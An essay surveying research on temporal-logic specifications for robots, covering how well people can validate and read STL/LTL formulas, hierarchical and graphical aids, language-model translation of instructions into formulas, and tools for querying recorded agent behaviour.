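Several formulas can fit the same behaviour equally well. In the capture-the-flag scenario with the flag-seeking opponent, Yuasa and colleagues compared TLNet with four other methods. The five methods' most frequent answers were all different, but each separated the agent's runs from random movement with 94% or 95% accuracy. One amounted to "eventually both agents are outside the blue territory", which doesn't refer to a flag. Accuracy alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the formula that describes the agent's actual task.

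One way to choose between rival formulas is to find a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, ask a person to label such trajectories as acceptable or not. In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before the next pickup, while a rival formula requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the rival formula, so the person's label for it eliminates one of the two.

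Their software keeps a list of all formulas up to a chosen size that agree with the answers so far, up to 5.1 million formulas. In tests with 36 target formulas, it identified every target when it compared all the remaining formulas. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 when sequences were limited to those possible in a given environment. However, the answers came from a program that knew the target and didn't make the mistakes a person might, and the researchers set the size limit just above the target's size.

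Asking fewer questions has a drawback, because the environment can make different formulas indistinguishable. Suppose a robot's goal is behind a locked door that it can open only with a key. "Eventually reach the goal" and "eventually take the key, and then reach the goal" are then true of the same runs. If someone leaves the door open, a robot following the first formula will ignore the key, but no amount of data from the original environment could have shown this. Roy and Huang therefore prove only that their method finds a formula that is true of the same runs as the right one in the original environment.

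Their method also recovers what a person would accept, which may differ from what a trained policy does. A policy can't label a trajectory as acceptable, so an engineer could instead test the robot in a situation where the rival formulas predict different behaviour, such as the same room with the door open. This would show which formula predicts the robot's behaviour better, though a policy trained on an ordinary reward may not follow any short formula closely.

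All these methods also depend on people to choose what a formula can mention. In the policy-comparison search, someone had included a predicate for the vase and the software couldn't leave it out, so the vase appeared in the description of a robot to whose task it was irrelevant. TLNet can drop irrelevant predicates, but no method here can add a missing one without further input. Cho and colleagues learned the exact distances in their formulas, but they gave the software measurements related to the true constraint, such as the distance from the peg to the hole. If a robot slows down near children and its designers supplied predicates only for walls and furniture, the search will still return a formula about walls and furniture.

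## Experiments on whether people can predict a robot from its formula

A formula that correctly describes a robot is useful only to people who draw the right conclusions from it. Before 2023, researchers who called temporal logic interpretable rarely checked whether people reading the formulas understood them correctly.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how rarely researchers test the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none built that research into its method. No paper tested its claim on anyone other than its authors. Searching one database with one set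 of keywords will have missed some papers, but the result fits the work on robots described so far. Siu and colleagues list the 2019 hot dog paper among those that assume readability.

They also quote some of the formulas in this literature. One that they call simple, which another team's software had learned from data, is (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ is G[470,491](z < 1.69),
- φ₂ is G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31), and
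- φ₃ is F[473,491](y < 10.54).

In English, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490. Otherwise, y drops below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491. Every symbol in the formula has an exact meaning, but a reader of this translation may not know what behaviour it describes. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability to humans.

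Earlier experiments had all used people with some training. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists who knew Z, a language for specifying software. They often used the shortcuts that people use in everyday language, especially when a formula referred to familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a 2014 study of students on a specification course, 89% of answers about the meaning of Z's symbols were correct, but only 63% of answers about incomplete operations were.

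### A specification and how to check it

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can validate a specification, that is, check that it permits only the behaviour they want. Siu also worked on a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). Both experiments used games on a grid, and participants in effect had to judge whether a robot that follows the given rules exactly will always win.

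In the 2024 game, a blue robot has 30 steps to reach an objective and must never come within one space of a red player. The red players don't move. The specifications restrict the robot's column X and row Y, with the operators written as words. Here is an invented example in that style:

EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 9 AND Y = 1)
AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 20 (X < 4 OR X > 6 OR Y > 3)

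Suppose the robot starts at (1, 1) and at each step either stays still or moves one square up, down, left or right. The objective is at (9, 1) and a red player stands at (5, 2), so the robot loses if it enters columns 4 to 6 in rows 1 to 3. The formula requires the robot to reach the objective in time (the "eventually" clause) and to stay out of those squares (the "always" clause).

A winning route is easy to find. The robot goes up to row 4, across to column 9 and down to the objective, which takes 14 steps and satisfies both clauses. But the specification is invalid because the ban on the danger area ends at time 20. A robot could wait at (3, 1) until then and drive straight along row 1. It would enter the danger area at time 21 and reach the objective at time 26, which satisfies the specification but loses the game.

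To repair the specification, the ban must last until at least time 27. A ban until time 25 would rule out the direct route, because the robot needs six steps to reach the objective from (3, 1). But a robot waiting on the far side, at (7, 1), could still step left into the danger area at time 26, turn round and reach the objective at time 29.

Few people would think of a robot that behaves like this, but validation covers every route the formula permits. A single losing route proves a specification invalid, so finding winning routes, however many, isn't enough to show that it is valid. The specifications in the 2024 experiment were longer than this one.

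### The 2023 experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers from the public and by emailing research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants rated their own knowledge of the field. The researchers lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. They then classed 13 participants as familiar with formal methods and the other 49 as not familiar.

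The game was a version of capture-the-flag in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, who again stood still. Participants learned the rules and the STL notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. For each case they chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
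- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it would let blue lose.

Participants saw specifications in three formats. The raw format was the formula, which for the invented example would be F[0,30](x = 9 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G[0,20](x < 4 ∨ x > 6 ∨ y > 3). The text format replaced the symbols with English words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The tree format arranged the propositions as a decision tree, which many machine-learning researchers consider inherently interpretable.

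On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would average 10 correct. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would average 15, which is more than the participants averaged.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though the text spelled out the meaning of the symbols, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. Participants preferred the text, and several wrote that having the meanings spelled out helped. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. Accuracy tended to be slightly lower for longer and more deeply nested specifications, but the effect wasn't significant. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols,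 so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of length on larger ones.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its rank correlation with score was 0.28, and scores varied widely even among people who knew the field.

### Approval bias and overconfidence

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented example, this would mean finding the 14-step route and answering "valid".

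The answer options may explain part of this pattern. A participant who noticed that something was wrong with a specification could still lose the point by choosing the wrong kind of invalidity, whereas recognizing a valid specification was enough to earn it. However, Vinter had found a similar bias in people who checked specifications written in Z.

If the bias is real, it matters more than the average score, because people validate a robot's specifications to catch the bad ones. Someone who approves nearly every specification may score respectably when most are good, but will still miss most of the bad ones.

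Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, which is too little to be useful in practice. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment differed from real work in several ways. The task was new to everyone, and even experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. Participants did not know how often specifications in this game were valid, whereas an operator may know a system's record. They earned money for correct answers but lost none for approving a bad specification, and people might be more careful if they could lose their job over a mistake. However, Siu told MIT News that the rule sets, none longer than a paragraph, were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".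 Siu concludes that researchers should work on how they present specifications rather than abandon them.

### Asking people to show their work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve validation with active learning, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. Participants had to steer the robot through the grid to produce example trajectories. They had to supply three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that satisfied it before answering "invalid".

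The researchers divided 51 of the 55 participants into three groups, and everyone in these groups judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid". One group produced trajectories without learning whether they obeyed the specification. Another used software that rejected any trajectory that broke the specification. A control group answered the questions without producing any trajectories. The other four participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed them separately.

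| Group | People | Gave up | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories without feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |

The researchers afterwards identified eight people who had given up, using signs such as very short answering times, and excluded them. The remaining participants averaged 65%. Each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.453).

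Producing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent but did not clearly improve their accuracy. But with only about 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the feedback group's advantage over the control group, calculated from the printed means and standard deviations, runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. Hurley and colleagues add that everyone had a single session, while many studies that show strong effects of active learning run for a semester or longer.

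In the group without feedback, 34% of the submitted trajectories broke the specification, although it was always possible to obey it. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole clauses, and some were too short to mean anything. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 trajectories.

Understanding the constraints was not enough for a correct judgement. When the specification was valid, participants who answered correctly were more likely to have supplied trajectories that obeyed the rules. When it was invalid, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so. We would expect this if people found three permitted winning routes, as the task required, but never found the permitted losing one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that making examples may even have focused participants on a small part of what the specification allowed.

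One participant described a better strategy: imagine a robot that is trying to get tagged. If the rules made that impossible, the next step was to check whether the robot could fail to reach the goal within 30 steps. In the invented example, a reader using this strategy would soon find the gap in the rules after time 20.

The experiment doesn't show what makes a specification hard. Fourteen participants expressed confusion or frustration with the task. Four mentioned trouble with nested operators, but neither nesting nor length significantly predicted accuracy. The lowest-scoring question, with 32% correct answers, contained a "not", but other questions with "not" had typical scores.

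Two findings from 2023 did not recur. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect on accuracy, though only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. A specification's validity also had no significant effect, so there was no clear approval bias. Possible reasons include the change from three answers to two and the smaller number of judgements. As before, participants' confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right.

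### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

It would be tempting to conclude that people had improved by 20 percentage points between the experiments. The designs differ too much for that.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
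| Levels of nesting | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Format | Raw formula, text or tree | Formula with operators as words |
| Excluded people who gave up | Not reported | Yes |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Merging the two kinds of "invalid" answer in the 2023 experiment could only have raised its score. The longer specifications in 2024 should have made the task harder, if length matters, but excluding people who gave up probably raised the average. Neither experiment produced accuracy that anyone would accept for checking a real robot.

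Advocates of temporal logic can object that the settings were abstract, that many participants were novices and that validation is an unusually demanding test. Hurley and colleagues agree that the setting was abstract, but chose it so that every question would have an objectively correct answer. They argue that if people can't validate a simple aim such as winning a game, they are unlikely to do better with "watch out for nearby cyclists". On novices, they reply that expertise raised confidence far more than accuracy in the 2023 experiment. That experiment included only 13 experts and theirs only seven, so this is a reasonable warning but not a precise estimate of what trained people can do.

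### Misreadings of individual operators

To validate a specification, a person has to read it correctly and then search through everything it permits. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the first step on its own. They started the project after two of them attended a talk on using LTL to plan robot movements. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing LTL, and no one in the room noticed, even though some of the audience knew the logic.

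Students and researchers answered short questions about a panel with red, green and blue lights, and later about a toy locomotive. Depending on the question, they described a formula in English, wrote a formula to match an English sentence, or decided whether a given trajectory satisfied a formula. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) gave similar questions to beginners and extended the work to LTLf, the version for finite trajectories. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

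| Group | Describing a formula | Writing a formula | Checking a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% | – |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% | – |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% | – |
| 31 engineering students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| 24 engineering students after the lecture, 2022 | 39% | 63% | 20% |
| 22 computer science students, LTLf, 2023 | 16% | 21% | 2% |
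| 24 respondents from an LTLf symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| 18 computer science students, LTLf, 2024 | 16% | 25% | 3% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when describing them. People who specify robots therefore have the harder task, and people who only read a specification can't assume that it matches what its writer meant. Checking trajectories was the easiest task for the groups that did it.

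The error rates of 15% to 24% among trained readers were for single formulas with a few operators, and errors can accumulate in longer formulas. If a reader had an independent 15% chance of misreading each clause, they would have a 48% chance of making at least one mistake in a formula with four clauses, such as the one for the toaster. This is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and some of the toaster clauses are easier than the survey questions.

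Many mistakes followed a pattern. The next table applies the main ones to robots, with "slot" and "closed" as in the toaster task.

| Formula | Common misreading | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| closed U slot | The hand may never reach the slot, as long as the gripper stays closed. | The hand has to reach the slot. |
| closed U slot | The gripper opens when the hand reaches the slot. | The gripper may stay closed. |
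| F A ∧ F C | Visit A, then C. | Visit both, in any order. |
| G(slot ⇒ X open) | After reaching the slot, the gripper stays open for good. | The gripper is open one step after each step at the slot. |
| F(press ∧ X G ¬press) | Press the button exactly once. | Press it at least once and eventually stop. |
| X X X open | The gripper is open for the next three steps. | The gripper is open three steps from now. |

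About half of the logic students in 2021 made the first of these mistakes, treating "until" as if its second condition might never occur. So did two of the 29 researchers. English also encourages the opposite mistake, which is to assume that the first condition must end once the second occurs. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their talk *Eventually, Understanding*. If a robot won't leave its dock until its battery is full, it may still stay there afterwards. But if its motor is always on until it reaches its destination, most listeners assume that the motor then stops. The logical "until" allows the first condition to end or continue in either case. A reader who thinks that "until" already requires the gripper to open might delete the toaster formula's last clause as redundant.

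Even specialists made the error about pressing a button once. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning "Red is on exactly once", and 14 people wrote one that ruled out later red lights but allowed earlier ones. Eight of the 24 wrong answers of this type came from the symposium, where people answered separately for LTL and LTLf. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Some beginners mistakenly read one "next" as covering several steps, but no one in the LTLf groups did. When engineering students were asked to forbid three red states in a row, 11 of their answers were G(¬X X X red), which forbids any red state from the fourth onwards.

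Seven answers, one of them from the symposium, contained an error about finite trajectories. For example, the formula G(red ⇒ X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires every red state to be followed by a non-red state and then another red state. One respondent described this correctly but added that the trajectory must have at least three states. In fact, no finite trajectory with a red state can satisfy the formula, because each red state requires another two states later. A trajectory with no red states satisfies it at any length.

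*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent data from an online LTL tutor. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common error, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was reading an "always" into a formula that didn't contain one. The tutor targets each learner's weak points and bases its wrong options on known misconceptions, so the overall error rate isn't an estimate of how often people misread formulas in practice. But the same errors do occur well beyond the original classes.

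Greenman and colleagues note that their scenarios were very simple and that practitioners would normally have software to help them. They suspect that people make many other errors with more complicated formulas. Part of their later response to the problem is to avoid formulas by having people who know almost no LTL classify example trajectories instead.

### Following a robot through its task

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of either validation experiment. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (August 2026) still describes it as hard for people without training to judge whether a formula matches a requirement. The most encouraging result, from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), concerns a different task. People with no training in logic did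 well at interpreting and forming LTLf queries about an agent, although some ignored the constraints in a query.

Participants in both validation experiments had to judge every plan that a specification allowed, including plans that no policy would be likely to learn. They never saw a trained policy or an automaton with its current stage marked, and they were not asked to follow which step a learning robot was on. In the invented example, a robot trained to reach the objective quickly would gain nothing by waiting until time 20, so someone who predicted the 14-step route might be right about almost every run. But they would be wrong to call the specification valid, and the mistake would matter if a blocked path or a change in training made the robot late.

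An observer who reads "go to C, stay out of D" on a display has an easier job than a validator, because software has already worked out which stage applies. The closest evidence comes from the questions about single trajectories, which the LTLf groups got wrong in only 2% to 8% of cases and the engineering students in 20% to 27%. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the earlier trajectory data of Greenman and colleagues and found that people had more trouble recognising violations than successes. These questions had only two possible answers, so the choice of answers can't explain the difference, as it might in the 2023 game. If the same pattern held for someone watching a robot, they would be more likely to miss a broken rule than a completed step. But those participants had time to compare a whole trajectory with a formula, and none of them had to keep up with a moving machine.

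## Experiments with other ways of presenting and querying formulas

In the 2023 validation experiment, people did no better when words or a tree replaced the symbols. Other researchers have changed more than the notation by splitting long formulas into levels, replacing them with diagrams or menus, and using language models to translate between formulas and English.

Some of these aids help people write a formula for the behaviour they want, some help them read one, and some help them find and watch examples of what a robot does. Someone who can pick the right English translation of a formula from a list may still be unable to write the formula or predict the robot's next move.

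### Splitting a formula into levels

Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed a version of LTLf with several levels. The top level sets the order of the subtasks, and each subtask has its own formula below. In their user study, a robot arm sorts blocks. One instruction is to place the circle first, then the diamond and the star in any order, and the heart last. As a single "flat" formula, this is

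The robot must eventually pick up and then put down each of four objects: a circle, a diamond, a star and a heart. It must not pick up the diamond or the star until it has put down the circle, and it must not pick up the heart until it has put down both the diamond and the star. In temporal logic, this specification is written as F(pick_circle ∧ F put_circle) ∧ F(pick_diamond ∧ F put_diamond) ∧ F(pick_star ∧ F put_star) ∧ F(pick_heart ∧ F put_heart) ∧ (¬pick_diamond U put_circle) ∧ (¬pick_star U put_circle) ∧ (¬pick_heart U put_diamond) ∧ (¬pick_heart U put_star).

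The first four clauses require the arm to move every block, and the other four set the order. The hierarchical version is

| Level | Name | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Whole task | F(Circle ∧ F(Pair ∧ F Heart)) |
| Lower | Circle | F(pick_circle ∧ F put_circle) |
| Lower | Pair | F(pick_diamond ∧ F put_diamond) ∧ F(pick_star ∧ F put_star) |
| Lower | Heart | F(pick_heart ∧ F put_heart) |

Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online, all with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After an introduction to temporal logic, the participants saw a flat and a hierarchical specification for each of four tasks, in random order. For each specification, they chose which of four English instructions matched it.

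| | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |

Participants compared the two forms side by side for seven tasks and preferred the hierarchical one in 72.9% of answers. The exception was a task with only two simple ordering rules.

These figures cover 20 of the 25 respondents, because Luo and Liu excluded five who scored poorly on the matching questions. The exclusion makes both accuracies higher than they would be for the full group. If those five had answered at random, the averages for all 25 would be about 57% and 74%, which still favours the hierarchical form.

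The study is encouraging evidence that levels help people recognise a task, but it didn't test whether they could work out everything that a specification permits. The hierarchical form can permit behaviour that readers might not expect, because a lower-level formula counts as true at the step when the robot completes it. Suppose the arm places the diamond, then the circle, then the star, then the heart. "Pair" becomes true only when the star is in place, which is after "Circle", so this run satisfies the hierarchical specification. But it violates the flat formula and the English instruction, since the circle did not come first. Luo and Liu acknowledge that the two forms are not equivalent.

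Readers who know ordinary LTLf can also misread a hierarchical specification. If they substitute the lower formulas into the top one, they get a formula that allows the four blocks in any order, because nesting one "eventually" inside another adds no delay. Hierarchical specifications need their own rule for when a subtask counts as done.

Splitting a specification into hierarchical levels keeps the automata small. For two office tasks combined, the flat formula produced an automaton with 6,056 states and 325,745 transitions, while the hierarchical automata had 54 states and 85 transitions in total. The hierarchical specification was longer, with 90 operators instead of 60, but a person could follow it one subtask at a time.

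### Drawing a formula

*VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), an older project, is a graphical editor designed to help people write specifications without seeing the logic. It uses metric temporal logic, which, like STL, puts time limits on its operators. The user places blocks on a timeline, chooses an operator such as "always" or "at least once" for each, and enters the time limits in a fill-in-the-blanks sentence. The editor draws example signals that fit and generates the formula.

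Twenty students with little or no experience of system requirements and ten engineers from industry tried the editor after a 90-second tutorial. Each had up to 45 minutes to turn ten English sentences about a car into formulas. Experts graded the results from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The students averaged 4.43 and the engineers 4.76.

These are high grades, but no group wrote the same formulas by hand, so the study can't show how much the editor helped. Hoxha and colleagues claimed that untrained people cannot write such formulas unaided, but they based this on their own informal experience. Time spent on a task was unrelated to accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that participants didn't notice their mistakes.

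The task with the most errors required the car to exceed a speed of 80 at some point in the first 40 seconds, and then to keep its engine speed over 4,000 for 30 seconds. Another task said that *if* the car exceeded 80, the engine speed had to stay over 4,000. It is easy to confuse the two without noticing, but a car that never reaches 80 satisfies only the second. Hoxha and colleagues concluded that their tutorial should explain this difference better.

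The participants also started from a finished English sentence, whereas a designer has to decide what the car should do before using any editor.

### From a sentence to a formula

Language models may also make the editor unnecessary by translating English into formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) traces the history of this kind of translation. Early systems accepted only restricted forms of English, later ones used neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, and most now use large language models.

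One of their examples is the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". Translating it involves three steps:

1. Find the places and turn them into predicates, street_5 and parking_lot_2.
2. Choose the operators. "Visit" becomes "eventually", and "never" becomes "always not".
3. Combine them into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

A large language model can write the whole formula at once. Schön and colleagues also built a much smaller translator, with about 421 million parameters, that a robot can run offline. For simple instructions, it chooses answers to fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. For nested instructions, it fills in the formula one level at a time. Its output always follows the grammar of LTL but can still have the wrong meaning.

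To measure accuracy, the researchers compare each output with a reference formula. The output counts as correct if it is equivalent, meaning that exactly the same trajectories satisfy both. The order of the clauses doesn't matter, but ¬parking_lot_2 U street_5 would be wrong for the example because it lets the robot enter the parking lot after reaching street 5. The most recent results, from November 2026, are:

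| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to visit places and handle objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine-inspection robot | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Accuracy is highest for the mine robot, whose commands combine one to three patterns from a fixed list. For nested formulas, even the best model gets about one sentence in four wrong.

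Sentences from engineering documents may be harder still, though the available figures are for older models. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly without examples. In one case it treated "unless" as "not", when the sentence meant "until a condition occurs". On the requirements in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o reached at most 14.7%, and the paper's own system 27.8%. General-purpose models often used the wrong predicate names or invented new ones. A robot can't follow a formula with an invented predicate, because its software can't check whether that predicate is true.

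Comparison with a reference also assumes that each sentence has only one correct formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one sentence in a standard test set was so garbled that its meaning was unclear even when read with the reference formula. Well-written sentences can also have several meanings.

### One instruction, several formulas

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vague instructions from ambiguous ones. A vague instruction, such as "slow down soon", leaves out something the formula needs, in this case a time limit. An ambiguous instruction has more than one plausible meaning. One of the paper's examples is "within the next 30 seconds", which doesn't make clear when the 30 seconds begin.

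Suppose a user tells a delivery robot, "If someone comes near, drive slowly for the next 30 seconds." The 30 seconds could keep restarting while the person is near, or run only once, from the moment the person first comes near. The first two rows of the table give formulas for these readings. The last column applies them to a run in which someone is near the robot from second 20 to second 40.

| Formula | When the robot must drive slowly |
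|---|---|
| G(near ⇒ G[0,30] slow) | From second 20 to second 70 |
| G ¬near ∨ (¬near U (near ∧ G[0,30] slow)) | From second 20 to second 50 |
| F near ⇒ G[0,30] slow | From second 0 to second 30 |

A robot that speeds up at second 55 satisfies the second formula but violates the first. Both formulas are correct translations, so only the user can choose between them.

The third formula looks like a correct translation but is wrong, because it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the run. The robot could therefore drive at full speed at second 35 with the person still beside it. Fang and colleagues' worked example contains the same mistake. In it, one signal has to decrease for 30 seconds after another exceeds 0.2, and the user explains that the 30 seconds start when the other signal first exceeds 0.2. But in the final formula, F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) ⇒ G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5), they start at time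 0. The formula also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5.

ClarifySTL asks the user about such problems before it writes the final formula. One detector looks for missing information and another for ambiguity. For an ambiguous sentence, ClarifySTL writes several candidate formulas, translates each one back into English, compares the translations with the original sentence and asks about the differences. The detectors were right 90.9% of the time on average. In a human evaluation, ClarifySTL clarified 93.8% of the defective instructions. But as the worked example shows, a clear sentence can still lead to an incorrect formula.

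### Translating a formula back into English

Back-translation uses software to turn formulas into sentences, so that people need not learn the logic. This is a reasonable way to catch some errors, but it doesn't show that a reader can predict what the robot will do.

The sentence may be as ambiguous as the original instruction. "If someone comes near, drive slowly for 30 seconds" is a natural summary of all three formulas in the table. A user will probably approve it, whichever formula the robot has. A more exact sentence would avoid this problem, but the reader would still have to work out everything it permits, as in the validation experiments.

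Schön and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to rephrase training sentences, then had the model translate each new sentence into a formula without seeing the original. They kept 7,488 of 7,780 sentences because the formulas matched. This is a sensible filter for training data, but it doesn't test human readers, since the only reader involved was the language model.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* suggests two aids for people who don't know the logic. A language model can explain which part of the sentence led to which part of the formula, and a program called ltl2timeline can draw the formula as a timeline. For the delivery robot, a timeline could clearly show when the 30 seconds start. To find out whether such aids improve prediction, researchers would have to describe a situation, such as a person standing near the robot from second 20 to second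 40, and ask participants how fast the robot may drive at second 60.

### Using a translated formula to control a robot

A formula written by a language model can be useful even if no person reads it. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use STL to connect a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to a robot arm. Their system works as follows:

1. The model, GPT-5.4, receives an instruction and a camera image and writes one STL formula for the whole task, using predicates from a fixed library.
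2. Software splits the formula into subtasks, such as opening a drawer and then picking up an object. Every subtask keeps the prohibitions that apply throughout the task.
3. A fixed table matches each subtask's goal to a skill. For example, the predicate "grasped" calls the picking skill.
4. A controller plans the arm's path and adjusts it to increase the formula's robustness.
5. If the arm breaks a prohibition or misses a deadline, the model receives a record of the robustness values and makes a new plan.

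The controller uses conventional planning rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although a neural network helps it choose a grip. The results therefore concern the usefulness of an explicit formula, not how policies trained on one behave.

The researchers tested the system on 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, such as staying out of an area or waiting before a movement. They compared it with SmolVLA, a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into actions, and with a version of their system in which the language model wrote a numerical cost function instead of a formula.

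| | Completed the task | Broke a requirement | Completed it without breaking any |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The comparison with the cost function is more informative because the two systems are otherwise similar. On tasks with timing requirements, STeP succeeded 73% of the time and the other two never did. On a standard set of tasks without extra requirements, however, STeP completed 82%, while the best purely learned system completed 97%.

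The formula also helped the robot recover from failures. In one test, a ketchup bottle inside a drawer kept the drawer from closing. The robustness record showed that the drawer had stopped partway, and the model could infer that the bottle was in the way. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 when the model received no record of the failed attempt.

Torshizi and colleagues name two main limits. The system can't express a requirement if its library has no predicate for it, and the controller plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a distant deadline has little effect until it is close. The simulated tests also took object positions directly from the simulator, so the system didn't have to learn to recognise predicates. All these figures measure whether the robot did what the instruction required, not how often GPT-5.4 wrote the right formula or whether a bystander who read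 the formula could have predicted the arm's movements.

### Searching recorded behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) helps people learn about an agent by searching recordings of it for clips that match a description. This is the query system that untrained users tested with encouraging results. A temporal-logic formula expresses the viewer's question rather than the agent's task, so the system also works for policies trained on ordinary rewards.

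The researchers first let people ask questions in their own words. Many questions were too ambiguous to search for, such as a request to see a game character that "takes time before jumping on a log". The final version has drop-down menus for the start of the clip, its end, and a condition on what happens in between.

For example, a user studying a simulated car on a four-lane highway might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the car no longer behind another at some point. The software turns these choices into

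lane_1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane_4.

On a finite clip, the last part means that the car is in lane 4 in the final frame. Other software has already labelled every recorded frame with the predicates that are true in it. An automaton reads these labels forwards until it finds the end of a matching clip, and a second automaton reads backwards from there to find the start. The user then watches the clip and can refine the query.

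In the first study, 40 people recruited online had about ten minutes of training, then answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They matched clips to queries, descriptions to queries, and queries to descriptions. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions. Participants made nearly all their mistakes by confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or by ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. They used menus and never saw a formula, so the results don't show that they could read LTLf.

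The second study came closer to testing whether people understood an agent. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what made a simulated car suddenly start steering into other cars. Being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen triggered this behavior. Eight used the query system, and the other five watched clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important.

| | Query system | HIGHLIGHTS |
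|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the clips to check their guesses (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact cause | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

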